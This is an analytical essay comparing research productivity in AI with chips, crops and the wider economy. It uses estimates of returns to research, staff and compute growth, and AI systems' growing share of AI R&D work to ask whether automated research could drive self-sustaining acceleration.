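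Without the transformer, companies would have had to spend far more on compute to get the same results, and the extra spending needed would have grown every year. The idea and the compute multiplied each other's value, so there is no unique way to split the credit. But the inventors did their work in 2017, and its benefit kept growing because companies bought more compute. Treating a threefold or tenfold yearly gain as the output of that year's researchers therefore credits them with some of the gain that came from buying compute.

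## Did output per AI researcher rise or fall?

The test that Bloom and colleagues applied to chips and crops requires two growth rates, one for the technology and one for the research effort behind it. For AI, the usual measure of the technology is algorithmic efficiency, which by a common estimate triples every year, although part of that growth came from bigger training runs. Staff numbers at the leading companies have grown almost as fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that total staff at frontier labs grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. A separate estimate for OpenAI and Anthropic between 2022 and 2024 gives the same range.

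Suppose that efficiency and staff both triple every year. At growth rates this high, r has to be calculated from logarithms:

$$r = \frac{g_A}{g_S} = \frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1$$

Efficiency grows at the same rate each year, but the number of researchers producing that growth triples, so output per researcher falls by two thirds a year. It halves in just under eight months (ln 2 / ln 3 = 0.63 years), compared with about ten years for chips. After three years it has fallen 27-fold, more than it fell in chip research over four decades.

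As with chips, when progress is steady, the halving time of output per researcher depends only on hiring. A faster steady rate of progress would raise r but leave the halving time unchanged.

Output per researcher probably fell even if progress wasn't steady. It would have stayed constant only if the growth rate of efficiency had tripled every year, as staff did. Efficiency would then have risen threefold in the first year, 27-fold in the second and nearly 20,000-fold in the third, which nobody has observed. Even if yearly gains had sped up from threefold to tenfold over three years, the growth rate would only have doubled while staff grew 27-fold, so output per researcher would have fallen about 13-fold.

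Measuring progress in fixed steps gives a different result. Suppose 100 researchers raise efficiency from 1 to 3 in one year, and 300 researchers raise it from 3 to 9 in the next. Each researcher adds 0.02 in both years. If the staff had only doubled, to 200, each would have added 0.03 in the second year. So by this measure, output per researcher held steady or rose, as it did for chips.

### Who counts as an AI researcher?

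The staff figures count all employees, including salespeople and lawyers. If a company grows from 500 employees to 1,500 while the share doing research falls from 80% to 50%, its total staff triples but its research staff only grows from 400 to 750. Frontier labs started selling products to a mass market during these years, so their research staff may well have grown more slowly than their total staff, which would make r higher.

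People outside the frontier labs also contribute. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson guess that hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do some kind of research on AI software, though most don't work on the most capable systems. Chan, Winter and colleagues write in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) that the frontier companies employ only thousands of researchers.

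I don't have a reliable growth rate for the number of AI researchers across the whole field, but Erdil and colleagues counted paper authors in two subfields. Their results imply that the number of authors grew about 1.9-fold a year in computer vision with deep learning (2012–2022) and 1.6-fold a year in reinforcement learning (2015–2019), where a program learns by trial and error. The table combines these rates, and those for company staff, with two estimates of efficiency growth in language models, of which the tenfold one is Anson Ho's.

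| Who is counted | Growth per year | Halving time of output per researcher | r if efficiency grows 3-fold a year | r if it grows 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-lab staff, high estimate | 3-fold | 8 months | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| OpenAI staff from late 2022 | 2.3-fold | 10 months | 1.3 | 2.7 |
| Frontier-lab staff, low estimate | 2-fold | 12 months | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| Authors in computer vision | 1.9-fold | 13 months | 1.7 | 3.6 |
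| Authors in reinforcement learning | 1.6-fold | 18 months | 2.4 | 5.1 |

The last two rows pair language models with counts of researchers in other subfields, partly from earlier years, so they only illustrate how a slower-growing count would change the result.

An even broader count of researchers could change the result more. Suppose the number of people at frontier labs triples in a year, from 2,000 to 6,000, while the 200,000 researchers elsewhere grow by 20%. The total grows by only 22%, because the labs are a small part of it. If efficiency triples, r is then about 5.6, slightly higher than for chips. The 20% is invented, but a broader count can move AI's r from the bottom of the table to the level of the chip industry even though the researchers achieved the same things.

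Counting researchers at only a few young companies exaggerates the growth of effort. Counting Intel alone, for example, would have cut r for chips from 5.1 to about 2.6. But a count of everyone who publishes on AI is too broad, because it includes many people whose work has nothing to do with language models.

A count of language researchers would leave out people in other fields whose ideas language models use. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give the example of "residual connections", which let information skip over layers of a network. Transformers use them, and the idea drew heavily on work in computer vision. Ho and Whitfill think staff and compute have probably grown more slowly at universities than at companies, so including universities would raise r. They also mention the counterargument that outside ideas may be less useful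 because nobody knows whether they will work at the scale of a frontier model.

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort by dividing spending by wages, which avoids the question of job titles. Based on Cottier and colleagues' cost figures, the research effort behind OpenAI's best model rose roughly 20-fold in the 2.8 years between GPT-3 and GPT-4, or about 2.9-fold a year. If efficiency tripled each year, r was again about 1, or a little higher after accounting for rising wages. This is the closest match to the method used for chips, although it covers only one company's flagship project.

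### Estimates from chess, vision and language

Besiroglu's 2020 master's thesis, which Clancy used to compare machine learning with other industries, was an early attempt to measure research productivity in AI. It used results on 93 machine-learning benchmarks and found that productivity was falling. But benchmark scores can't go above 100%, so measured productivity may fall as scores approach that limit, even if the field isn't running out of ideas.

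Later estimates use efficiency instead. The best data come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers have recorded its progress in detail since 2013. Erdil and colleagues converted gains in its playing strength into the increase in computing speed that would have had the same effect. In their conversion, a doubling of speed equals about 99 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players. They measured research effort by the number of tests the project ran each day on proposed changes to the program.

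Stockfish's efficiency grew 55% a year and the number of tests grew 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of 2.4, but a model fitted to 255 measurements gives only 0.83. The simple ratio is accurate only if progress has settled at a rate that the growth in effort can sustain. With an r of 0.83, 23% more tests each year would eventually sustain efficiency growth of about 19% a year, so the model implies that Stockfish was still improving much faster than it could in the long run.

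The same problem could affect the calculation for frontier labs. In the idea production function, the growth rate of a technology changes over time according to

$$\frac{d \ln g_A}{dt} = \lambda g_S - \beta g_A$$

Dividing the growth rates overstates r if progress is slowing down, because the right-hand side is then negative, and understates r if progress is speeding up. Ho and Whitfill suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, may have sped up algorithmic progress. If so, the true r for language models is higher than the ratio of the growth rates.

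Even the chess result isn't conclusive. The statistical link between tests and progress is fairly strong (p = 0.004), but people may run more tests when they expect a line of research to succeed, and Erdil and colleagues couldn't correct for this. A single innovation in 2020, using a small neural network to evaluate positions, also caused a sudden jump in efficiency.

For four other kinds of software, they had only an average rate of progress and a count of authors. They started with a very wide range of possible values for r, 0.03 to 37, and narrowed it using that one observation. The central results are close to what you get by dividing the growth rates. The method is mainly useful for showing how uncertain those results are.

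Some of the inputs are also rough. One of the four cases is SAT solvers, programs that check whether a long list of logical conditions can all be true at once. Erdil and colleagues assumed that these solvers doubled in efficiency every two years, because another study had found that software contributed at least as much as hardware to their progress. The high r for SAT solvers therefore depends partly on Moore's law.

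Ho and Whitfill applied a similar method to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, but measured effort by the number of papers. They reasoned that more productive researchers publish more, so a paper count partly adjusts for differences in ability. Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, and the only one whose 90% interval (1.1 to 3.2) lies entirely above 1.

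Papers are a poor measure of effort at companies, though, where many people train models without publishing anything. The underlying exponents are also hard to believe. λ averages 1.4 across the three subfields, even though duplicated work should push it below 1. A λ of 1.4 means doubling the number of researchers would speed up progress about 2.6-fold. With so little data, the method can't estimate λ and β separately, so only their ratio is of much use.

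Besides the result for computer vision, Forethought looked at algorithms in general, whose efficiency on large problems improved by a median of 28% a year. Between 1970 and 2014, American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of 4, which Forethought says to treat with a lot of skepticism.

Forethought then raised its estimates because measures of training efficiency leave out other improvements. Developers can make a finished model better with further training or by giving it tools, and a new model may have abilities its predecessors didn't have at all. Forethought thinks each of these corrections could as much as double the estimate, and settles on a range of 1 to 4. The corrections are guesses, so I put less weight on the upper half of that range.

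Cunningham and colleagues make the simple calculation for frontier labs, but include compute in research effort. They assume that experimental compute triples every year, as staff does, so total effort triples however the companies divide their budgets between the two, and r is 1. However, their figure for efficiency growth comes from a study of models released between 2012 and 2023, while their figure for staff growth covers 2022 to 2025. If research effort grew more slowly in the earlier period, r was higher.

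| Estimate | Field | Measure of effort | r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess program, 2013–2024 | tests per day | 0.8 | standard error 0.15 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision, 2012–2022 | authors | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | authors | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | authors | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |
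| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming, 1998–2018 | authors | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Three subfields of AI | papers | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 3.2 |
| Forethought | AI software | several | – | 1 to 4 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Frontier language models | staff and compute | 1 | – |

Ranges for authors and papers are 90% intervals, and the Ho and Whitfill range covers all three subfields. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under fixed limits.

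Whether r is 0.8 or 1.4 hardly matters for comparing AI with corn. Most of these researchers argue over the difference because they wanted to know whether AI systems could keep accelerating their own improvement, and in simple models the threshold for that is an r of 1.

### Compute grew along with staff

AI researchers had far more compute to work with each year, so some of the progress attributed to them may be due to their equipment. Ho and Whitfill tried to include both. They estimate that from late 2022 OpenAI's staff grew 2.3-fold a year (0.85 in logarithms) and its compute spending grew 3.7-fold (1.3). They guess that compute made up about two thirds of research spending, and weight the growth rates accordingly:

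$$g_S = 0.67 \times 1.3 + 0.33 \times 0.85 \approx 1.15$$

If efficiency grows about threefold a year (a log growth rate of 1.1), the return on research, r, is 0.96. Counting only staff as effort raises r to 1.3, and counting only compute lowers it to 0.85. The weighting of staff and compute therefore makes little difference to the total return on research, but much more to how much of the progress is credited to researchers.

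Statistics can't settle that question as long as both inputs grow exponentially. In the American economy, research effort and productivity are so closely correlated (0.974) that, according to Erdil and colleagues, 67 years of data are only about as useful for separating λ from β as three independent years would be. AI has a much shorter record, and its staff, compute and efficiency have all risen together.

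Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* suggests one reason software and hardware have improved at similar rates. Better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas, some of which make software more efficient. If this is right, hiring more researchers without buying more chips would achieve less than we would expect from the historical ratio.

Extra researchers working with a fixed amount of compute get less than the measured return, but how much less depends on the assumed formula. If each input contributes in proportion to its share of spending, they get only a third of that return, and Ho and Whitfill's estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6. Forethought makes a smaller correction, from 1–4 to 0.5–2, because it expects researchers to find ways of learning more from small experiments. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that could help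 estimate the reduction, such as giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how many innovations they find.

Headcounts also leave out AI systems that do research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its AI systems did 26% of the company's research and development work by August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% in March. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models rose 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. Cunningham and colleagues left this compute out of their calculation because it was probably small until recently. A calculation for 2026 would have to include it, or human researchers would appear more productive than they are.

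### How much of r comes from scale?

In Byrnes's example, measured efficiency rises 39% a year even though nobody improves on the transformer. If AI companies tripled their staff every year, dividing the growth rates would give an r of 0.3, but the true return on the new researchers' work would be zero.

Cunningham and colleagues quote Gundlach's estimates that efficiency has grown about 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models. If staff triple every year, r is 0.4 for small models and 0.8 for frontier models; if staff double, it is 0.6 and 1.3. If companies stop expanding their compute so quickly, Chan and colleagues expect the historical estimates to be too high for the same reason.

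But the small-model figure may understate what researchers achieved. Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have concentrated on methods that work well at large scale because they expected their companies to keep buying compute. If compute had stopped growing, they might have looked for other methods and found more of them. Efficiency at a fixed scale therefore measures how much small models benefited from research that was mostly aimed at large ones. The return on that research probably lies between the two figures.

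Forethought raises the possibility that each increase in compute made possible a new set of easy improvements. In that case, if compute stopped growing, researchers would be left working on the same set, and their returns would diminish faster than the record so far suggests.

### Is efficiency the right measure of output?

Measures of training efficiency can leave out the improvements that users notice most. OpenAI made ChatGPT by adapting an existing model, GPT-3.5, to hold useful conversations and giving it a simple interface. As Forethought notes, it is hard to say how much progress this was, but these changes made the model much more useful without making training more efficient.

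Another possible measure is the cost of running a model. Chan and colleagues cite research showing that the price of reaching a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. If staff tripled each year, r would be between 2 and 6. The fall in prices overstates what AI researchers achieved, because chips also became cheaper. Forethought adds that falling profit margins may have contributed too.

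Effective compute is a broader measure that counts bigger training runs as well as better methods. If training compute grew 4.2-fold a year and efficiency grew threefold, effective compute grew nearly 13-fold. Dividing the logarithm of that growth by the logarithm of a tripling in staff gives an r of 2.3. This makes AI researchers look more than twice as productive, but only because it counts the extra chips their employers bought as research output.

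The value of r depends on the unit of output, even when everyone agrees on how much progress was made. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability as the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that scale, a 1% rise in effective compute raises capability by about 6.5%, so an r of 1 for efficiency becomes 6.5 for capability. If output is instead accuracy in Ord's sense, the same r becomes 0.05 under Kaplan's formula.

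Efficiency is the natural measure for a comparison with chips, because a method that halves the training compute a model needs is worth about as much to an AI company as a chip that halves the price of computing. Erdil and colleagues' rule for choosing a measure doesn't help here, because if efficiency satisfies it, the other two measures do too.

### AI beside chips, crops and the economy

The table compares AI with other fields, using frontier-lab staff and a threefold yearly gain in efficiency for the central case.

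| Field | Growth of research effort per year | Halving time of research productivity | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 6.8% | 10 years | 5 |
| AI, frontier labs | 100% to 200% | 8 to 12 months | 1 to 1.6 |
| Chess program | 23% | 3 years | 0.8 |
| American agriculture | – | – | 0.4 to 0.7 |
| American economy | 4.3% | 13 years | 0.25 to 0.32 |
| Corn, seed research only | 7.8% | 7 years | 0.14 to 0.18 |

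Forethought also gives an r of about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, based on how much computing a dollar bought between 2006 and 2022. This is probably the most useful comparison, since better methods and cheaper chips both add to effective compute. Each doubling of cumulative research on graphics chips halved the cost of computing about five times, while each doubling of research at frontier labs produced only one or two halvings of the compute needed to train a model.

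Bloom and colleagues measure research input by dividing all research spending by wages, while most estimates for AI count people or papers. Chan and colleagues want to know what extra labour would achieve with compute held fixed, which they point out must be less than what extra labour and equipment achieve together. But the estimates for AI that include both staff and compute are also close to 1, so different definitions of effort can't explain most of the gap between AI and chips.

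For frontier labs to match the chip industry's r of 5, efficiency would have to grow 32-fold a year if their staff doubled annually, or 243-fold if it tripled. Anson Ho's 80% interval for efficiency growth ends at 50-fold a year, so 32-fold is barely possible and 243-fold is very unlikely. Counting the whole research field instead of just frontier labs could bring AI's r up to 5, but only if the field grew much more slowly than the parts Erdil and colleagues measured.

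It is much easier to show that AI has done better than corn. Even if staff tripled every year, r would fall to corn's level only if efficiency grew by about 22% a year or less, and all the main estimates for language models are higher than that. The comparison with agriculture as a whole is less secure, because the estimates for small models overlap with those for agriculture.

The evidence that AI's r lies between those of chips and crops is therefore fairly good, but its exact value is uncertain. Output per researcher fell faster in AI than in any other field because AI companies expanded their research so quickly. If they had increased their research effort by only 6.8% a year, as the chip industry did, and r were 1, their efficiency gains would eventually have been 6.8% a year, compared with the 35% that chip researchers achieved.

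## Can compute take the place of human researchers?

AI companies have expanded their staff and their compute together, so the historical record can't show how much progress either would produce without the other. A company could replace researchers with compute either by running more experiments, so that its researchers depend less on guessing which ideas will work, or by running AI systems that do the research.

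### Where research compute goes

AI companies use most of their development compute for experiments rather than for training the models they release. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You of Epoch AI that about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs and the other 90% to experiments. Denain and Wu (2026) found similar shares at Chinese companies, and Morrison and colleagues found them for the OLMo 3 family of models.

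Experimental compute includes small tests of new ideas, but also failed runs and large models that a company decided not to release. Nobody outside the companies knows how much goes to each.

### How to measure substitution

Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. It is the percentage by which the ratio of two inputs changes when their relative price changes by 1%. Suppose a lab has one unit of compute per researcher, and the price of compute halves relative to wages. If the lab moves to four units per researcher, σ is 2 (ln 4 / ln 2). If it moves to 1.4 units, σ is about 0.5.

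Inputs with a σ above 1 are substitutes, and a lab with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. Inputs with a σ below 1 are complements, and whichever is scarce holds back the whole project. A standard formula for research effort F, with compute K and researchers L counting equally at the start, is:

$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2} K^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}} + \tfrac{1}{2} L^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\right)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

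The table uses this formula to show how many times larger research effort becomes if a lab adds researchers and keeps its experimental compute the same.

| Increase in researchers | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 100-fold | 30 | 10 | 2.0 | 1 |
| 1,000-fold | 266 | 32 | 2.0 | 1 |

If σ is 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could only double research effort. The value of σ hardly matters while a lab hires people and buys chips at similar rates, but it matters a great deal if AI systems can multiply the number of researchers a thousandfold within a few years.

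### Two opposite answers from the same labs

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. If a lab picks the cheapest mix of inputs, then

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma \ln\frac{w}{p} + \text{constant}$$

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu took headcounts from the data company PitchBook and compute prices from the cost of renting the chips each lab probably used. For wages they relied on DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where they could, and otherwise on job adverts and salary websites.

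Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and the labs used far more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 2.58, so compute and researchers look like good substitutes.

In their other model, Whitfill and Wu counted experiments instead of operations. If researchers can learn about a flagship model only from tests at, say, 1% of its size, each test needs more compute as the flagship grows. The number of useful experiments is then proportional to research compute divided by the compute used to train the flagship. This model gives a σ of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

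A hypothetical lab shows how one history can support both conclusions.

| | Year 1 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 100 | 400 |
| Units of research compute | 100 | 1,600 |
| Price of a unit, in yearly salaries | 1 | 0.5 |
| Units needed for one useful experiment | 1 | 16 |
| Number of experiments | 100 | 100 |
| Price of an experiment, in yearly salaries | 1 | 8 |

The price of compute halved and compute per researcher rose fourfold, so σ is 2. But the price of an experiment rose eightfold, and the lab cut experiments per researcher only fourfold, so σ is 0.67 (ln 4 / ln 8). The lab kept paying for experiments despite the higher price, which suggests that its researchers couldn't do without them.

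Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the models. The data for the compute model are better, but adding the size of the flagship run to the regression changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if that model were correct.

The experiments model also has a serious weakness, which is that Whitfill and Wu had only one figure for research compute, a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every lab in every year, so they assumed that the number of experiments never changed. They acknowledge that this could make their estimate badly wrong. The ratio also seems to conflict with You's estimate that experiments used nine times as much compute as final runs, perhaps because the report's figure for training included large experimental runs. The level of the ratio wouldn't affect σ, but a change in it over time would.

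The compute model isn't robust either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently, its σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, slightly below 1, the line between substitutes and complements. Cunningham and colleagues are right to call the findings inconclusive, since they rest on 27 observations from four companies.

The disagreement is about whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large training run. Scaling laws suggest they often can, since companies use small models to forecast the loss of big ones. But the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale. A lab that compared them at a single small size would have badly underestimated that advantage, though testing several sizes could have shown it growing.

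In this model, more efficient algorithms wouldn't relieve a shortage of experiments. If a new method halves the compute needed for any result, it makes the experiments and the flagship run more powerful by the same proportion, so the lab can still run only as many near-full-size tests as before. Better judgement about which experiments to run would help.

### How much research do AI systems already do?

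*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes how Anthropic estimated that its AI model, Claude, led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated it. The company published only the combined shares, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

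Suppose a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, and Claude does 26% of the work without taking any staff time. The staff can then concentrate on the remaining 74%, which raises output by at most 35% (1/0.74). The same calculation gives a tenfold increase at 90% automation and a hundredfold increase at 99%. The tasks that AI systems learn last therefore affect output the most, unless the lab can do without them.

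Companies report much larger gains when they also count Claude's help with work that humans still lead. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, as cited by Cunningham and colleagues, reports that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But lines of code overstate progress, because AI systems can easily write long programs. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made them about four times as productive.

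Such estimates are unreliable. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed an earlier Anthropic staff survey in May and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions (METR, 2026). Earlier METR research also showed that people find it hard to judge how much AI speeds them up.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

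A better test is whether Anthropic's models are improving faster. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company between August and October 2026, examining benchmark scores, training compute and staff numbers, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They found that Anthropic is improving its models roughly twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain this. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

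The range around that estimate is wide. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) explains that METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated how good its models were, which would make the later improvement look faster than it was.

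Outsiders can't settle whether compute can take the place of human researchers, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it did this to protect information that could help other developers.

If the estimate is right, algorithmic progress must have sped up by more than the headline figure. Suppose that training compute kept growing 4.2-fold a year, that algorithmic efficiency used to grow threefold a year, and that ECI scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute. Under these assumptions, compute accounted for 57% of the earlier progress. For overall progress to become 1.9 times as fast, algorithmic progress would have to become about three times as fast. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, it alone made algorithmic progress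 about 2.7 times as fast.

Most of this came from AI systems helping human researchers. Globaia, summarising METR's findings, reports that AI can't yet on its own make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

### Can AI systems choose good experiments?

Human researchers still contribute judgement, or "taste", about what to try next. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested part of this skill by giving AI models eight unpublished research problems, such as choosing training data for a language model. The model designed experiments and interpreted the results, but a separate AI system wrote and ran the code, so programming skill didn't affect the outcome. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single chip. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions, and the best human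 attempt at each problem was the standard.

Each model's score was its compute multiplier, which is the compute the expert used divided by the compute the model needed to reach the same result. If the expert took 40 hours and the model took 20, the multiplier was 2. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' attempts, including their pay. The multiplier of the leading models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and every three months after that.

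A multiplier of 2 has the same effect as doubling the experimental compute, at least on these problems. If the same improvement carried over to frontier research, it would ease the shortage of experiments in Whitfill and Wu's second model.

But the models' final results improved much less. Relative to the experts, final scores doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. The two measures can differ this much because progress on a problem slows towards the end. Suppose an expert spends the last 20 of 40 hours gaining a final 1%. A model that is 1% ahead of the expert at the halfway point gets a multiplier of 2, even if it never improves further.

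None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the research literature. Most of the better ones combined published methods. However, the human experts didn't invent anything new either, so 40 hours on one chip may be too little to make invention worthwhile. The tests also didn't include choosing which problem to work on, and every problem had a clear, quick measure of success. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid that measure on four of the problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, although with so few problems the drop wasn't statistically significant.

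### When research supplies its own researchers

The chip industry's r of about 5 never caused progress to run away, because transistors didn't design the next generation of chips by themselves. Companies had to keep hiring engineers. If AI systems did all AI research, better algorithms would let the same chips run more of them, and research effort S would grow in proportion to the level of technology A. Substituting S = A into the idea production function gives

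$$g_A = \theta A^{\lambda} A^{-\beta} = \theta A^{\lambda - \beta}$$

Progress now speeds up by itself if λ is larger than β, meaning r is above 1. If r is 1, the growth rate stays constant, and if r is below 1, progress slows down.

In a lab where λ is 1 and β is 0.5, r is 2. When efficiency doubles, the lab has twice as many AI researchers, but each is 29% less productive in percentage terms, so progress becomes 41% faster. In a second lab, λ is still 1 but β is 2, so r is 0.5. The same doubling makes each researcher 75% less productive, and progress slows by half. Both labs have diminishing returns, but these outweigh the growth of the workforce only in the second.

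Chan and colleagues calculate how fast efficiency could grow after full automation, using average values from Ho and Whitfill's estimates (λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01). The first doubling of efficiency takes 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

That timing depends on more than r. Halving both λ and β leaves r the same, but the tenfold acceleration then takes about 32 months. Since the data can't separate λ from β, and a λ of 1.40 is implausibly high, the slower figure is easier to believe. The formula also breaks down soon after the acceleration. With the original values, the doubling times add up to only 19 months, at which point efficiency would be infinite. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that physical limits would stop the process before then.

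Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough inference compute to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, while an AI system uses about 500,000 tokens on tasks that would take a person up to eight hours. If expert-level systems use no more compute than current ones, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate ranges from 2 million to 200 million. But they would have to share the experimental compute that a few thousand people use today. Whitfill and Wu show that if σ is below 1, self-sustaining acceleration requires a negative β, meaning that ideas get easier to find. A fixed human workforce could then produce accelerating progress without any AI researchers, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

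Tadepalli examines what happens if humans keep some of the work. Acceleration then requires AI systems to become cheaper to run fast enough to expand the automated workforce, and to take over new tasks fast enough that the remaining human work doesn't become a bottleneck. Tadepalli's central estimate is 1.07 for workforce growth, barely above the required 1, and 3.45 for new tasks. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability. The model also leaves out experimental compute.

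### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Full automation is still hypothetical, so Cunningham and colleagues ask a question that labs could answer now: does each improvement in AI add enough to research effort to pay for the next improvement? They call progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up without any growth in human staff or compute. Their condition multiplies three numbers:

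$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

The last term is the gain in capability from better algorithms. A 1% rise in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's ECI score, so this term is 6.5. The middle term is the proportion by which one more ECI point raises research effort. If r is 1, the middle term has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

An extra ECI point requires about 15% more algorithmic efficiency, which takes about 15% more research effort when r is 1. If the improved model adds more than 15% to its developer's research effort, the next point takes less time than the last. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scored one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have had to add more than 15% to Anthropic's research effort for the next point to come faster.

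Cunningham and colleagues estimate the actual gain starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher. If AI made researchers four times as productive over those 16 points, as Anthropic's staff reported, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since 1.09¹⁶ is about 4.

The true average was probably lower. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and it measures the productivity of people, who are only one input to research. If people account for a third of research effort, a fourfold gain in their productivity raises total effort 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. METR's assessment gives a similar order of magnitude, about 6% per point if AI made algorithmic progress 2.7 times as fast over 16 points.

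However, the threshold of 15% assumes that r is 1, and published estimates of r vary.

| r | Research effort that one ECI point must add |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 1 | 15% |
| 1.5 | 10% |
| 1.9 | 8% |

A gain of 9% would be enough if r is 1.9, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models. But r could plausibly be 0.5 if experimental compute stays fixed, and labs would then be a long way from the threshold.

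An average over 16 points can also hide a recent increase. Suppose AI had made researchers 1.5 times as productive after the first ten points and four times as productive after all 16. Each of the last six points would then have raised productivity by about 18%, compared with an average of 9% over all 16. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

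Chan and colleagues write that newer systems are likely approaching the threshold, but the source they cite is an earlier version of Cunningham's paper, so this isn't independent support. METR's finding of a twofold acceleration is newer, but it is compatible with being on either side of the threshold. If AI doubled the speed of research once and then provided no further speedup, progress would jump and then gradually slow again.

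Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The 15% threshold is meant to determine whether it compounds, but nobody has yet directly measured the gain from a single ECI point.

### Will experiments or easy finds run out?

AI systems may also be fast mainly at finding easy improvements. METR researchers tested this with the NanoGPT speedrun, a competition to train a small language model as quickly as possible. They interviewed contestants and estimated that each 1% gain in speed costs about $2,500 in human labour. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI systems found their first gains much more cheaply, but improved little after the first few thousand dollars spent on each attempt.

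Cunningham and Shetty compare research by AI systems to picking apples. A system quickly picks the apples it can reach, and more searching then achieves almost nothing. Extra copies of the same model would therefore add little, but better models reach higher branches, so progress could come in spurts after each release.

Some improvements also have a limit. A program that uses half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast. If AI systems can improve only one part of training, the other part soon accounts for most of the compute. For example, if two steps each use half of the compute and AI reduces one step's use to zero, efficiency only doubles.

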